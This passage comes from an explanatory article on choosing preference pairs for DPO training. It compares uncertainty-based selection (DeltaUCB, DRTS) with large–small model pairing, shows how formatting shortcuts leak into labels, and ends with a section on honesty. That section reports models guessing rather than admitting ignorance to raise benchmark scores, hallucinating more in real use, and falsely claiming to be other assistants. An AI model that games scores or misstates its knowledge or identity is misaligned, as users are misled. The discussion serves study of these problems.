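Both methods rely on a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. It consists of 20 small networks that read the same internal representation of an answer and each output a score. The average of the scores is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimate gives an upper bound, and subtracting it gives a lower bound. Suppose there are three answers:

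| Answer | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the bounds allow. A could beat B by at most 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 and C by at most 2.5 − (−0.2) = 2.7, so the method picks A and C, even though B has the lower estimate. If C turns out to be good, the reward model learns from the unexpected result.

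Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) instead draws a random score for each answer from between its bounds and picks the answer with the highest score. Then it draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest. Here it would almost always pick A first, then B about two thirds of the time and C the rest.

The judge then labels the pair, and after every 64 prompts the reward model trains again on the labels collected so far.

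Melikidze and colleagues compared these methods with several others by training the same eight-billion-parameter model on the dataset each method produced. The table shows the gains in percentage points. The "UltraFeedback rule" is the usual binarisation rule applied to four random answers. The large–small pair is again Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Answers judged per prompt | Average gap in judge's score | AlpacaEval 2 | Other three tests | All four | Reward model on RewardBench 2 |
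|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 2 | 1.0 | +7.7 | +3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 4 | 0.9 | +7.2 | +2.5 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 3.3 | +28.9 | +5.2 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large–small pair | 0 | 1.6 | +31.6 | +7.7 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | +25.9 | +8.3 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | +28.1 | +6.7 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The four methods with wide gaps between chosen and rejected answers gained about three times as much as the UltraFeedback rule. An older method that seeks out the strongest answers gained 2.3 points, less than random selection. Its chosen answers averaged 4.9 out of 5 and its rejected ones 4.6, which left the model little to learn from. A wider gap isn't always better, though. Pairing the best answer with the worst produced twice the gap of the large–small pair but a smaller gain.

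AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 51% to 65% of the total gain from each of the four wide-gap methods. A language model grades that benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect biases that the grader shares with the labelling judge. On the other three tests, the scores for DRTS and the large–small pair are too close to show which is better.

The reported results for the new methods also benefited somewhat from luck. Over five random seeds, the average gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for pairing the best answer with the worst. Their advantage is therefore in needing fewer answers scored rather than in quality. This saving is partly hypothetical, because the researchers had the judge score all the answers in advance to make the experiments easier to run.

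Reward models trained on the large–small pair gained about a third as much on RewardBench 2 as those trained with the UltraFeedback rule. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of variety. A reward model has to rank answers from many sources, and one trained only on answers from two Qwen models may learn to tell the two apart by their quirks.

The ranking of methods also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues tried IPO and SimPO. IPO aims for a fixed difference between the answers' scores instead of an ever wider one. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the model and corrects for length.

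| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback rule | +3.6 | +13.5 | +18.1 |
| Best against worst | +11.1 | +15.1 | +14.8 |
| Large–small pair | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 |

Under SimPO, the UltraFeedback rule did as well as DRTS, so the importance of a wide gap depends partly on using DPO. AlpacaEval 2 again accounted for a large share (78%) of the UltraFeedback rule's total gain under SimPO.

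Wide-gap pairs help partly because even a weak judge can label them quite reliably. This fits the success Afzali, Jeon and Brbić had with a small labelling model and confidence weights. It may also explain why Tülu 3's five judges led to such similar models, since judges should disagree mostly about close pairs.

### When the gap teaches style

With a fixed pair of models, any habit that distinguishes the two also predicts the label. In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out by how much. Suppose the large model shows some feature, such as a bulleted list, in a share p of its answers and the small model in a share q. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

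½ + ½ × |p − q|.

If the large model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this. The overall figure can also hide stronger shortcuts within a subject. If the large model uses more lists than the small one in maths answers but fewer in advice, the differences may cancel out overall, but a model trained on the labels can still learn each one.

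In a mixed pool, the difference varies from pair to pair because different models write the chosen and rejected answers. Curci and colleagues show that the shortcut disappears if the judge ignores style and style is unrelated to quality. Real judges don't ignore style, so a pool weakens the shortcut without removing it.

To test this, they kept the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset but replaced the judged answers with ones from a larger and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. They trained six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The original data improved all six, by an average of 2.2 points over seven benchmarks. The replacement data lowered the average by 0.4 points and made three of the models worse.

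Four other pairs gave similar results on four of the models, although two of the pairs matched or beat the original data for Mistral 7B. With OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the dataset was designed, the original data added 4.8 points on a set of four benchmarks, while the five pairs lowered the score by an average of 0.1.

Models trained on single-pair data told chosen from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more often during training, but did no better on benchmarks. This would be consistent with learning a shortcut. The shortcut could be length, since Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, but training on answers from pairs of OLMo 2 models, which barely differed in length, also gave poor results.

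Formatting may also contribute to the poor benchmark results. Curci and colleagues described answers to GSM8K problems by 11 features, such as bold text and the symbols that mark the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to identify the chosen answer from them. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%. They didn't retrain the models without these features, so the evidence linking this shortcut to the poor results is indirect.

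The researchers tested whether more variety helps without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results, had them write the answers, and always labelled the higher-tier model's answer as the chosen one. The table shows average gains in points. For the third column, they mixed answers from the models in the five single pairs, without adding new ones.

| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Same models mixed | Nine models in tiers | Original judged data |
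|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Mixing the same models is a cleaner test of variety, and it raised scores by less than half a point. The nine-model version did better for three of the four, but it also changed which models wrote the answers and how much they differed in quality. Most of its gain came from IFEval, one of the benchmarks the researchers had used to sort the models into tiers.

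These results conflict with the success of large–small pairs in Olmo 3, which used one of the same pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. Part of the difference may come from the models being trained. The large gains were in models with seven or eight billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, and the one exception has only a billion parameters.

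The choice of benchmarks probably matters too, since Curci and colleagues didn't use any that a language model grades. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the large–small pair also raised GSM8K and IFEval scores by about five points each in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. Settling the question would require training the same models on both kinds of data and evaluating them on the same tests. Until then, a developer who uses a large–small pair should at least check whether a simple classifier can identify the chosen answers from their formatting.

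### What the benchmarks can't show about honesty

None of the nine benchmarks in the Olmo 3 comparison tests whether a model is honest about what it knows, and some reward guessing over admitting ignorance. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, while "I don't know" never earns a point. If DPO makes a model guess more often, its score could rise while its answers become less honest.

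TruthfulQA comes closer, and it accounts for many of the gains outside AlpacaEval 2. All four wide-gap methods raised scores on it by 13 to 15 points. But its questions concern common misconceptions, and a model can learn to reject those while still inventing a book title when asked for a source.

Geng and Lambert describe a mismatch of this kind from the work on Olmo 3. Models did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more when people used them, and the developers traced this to length bias. Both could be true if longer answers contain more claims. For example, if a model makes ten claims per answer, each with a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of its answers contain at least one falsehood. If training lowers the error rate to 4% but doubles the number of claims, the share rises to 56%. The model would then do better on a test of single facts, even though readers would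 notice more mistakes.

The same developers found that their models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. A model can pick up this false claim from answers other models wrote, and ordinary benchmarks don't check for it. Ettinger and colleagues removed chosen answers with this fault but kept rejected ones, since a bad rejected answer can still provide a useful contrast.

Labelling by model size doesn't account for honesty. If the large model invents an answer and the small one admits that it doesn't know, the invented answer becomes the chosen one. A judge with an honesty rubric might detect the invention.

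Researchers could test how preference training affects honesty by asking a model questions with known answers before and after DPO, including some it can't answer. They could count how often it invents something and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. They would also need to keep the answers at a similar length, so that they don't mistake a change in the number of claims for a change in honesty.
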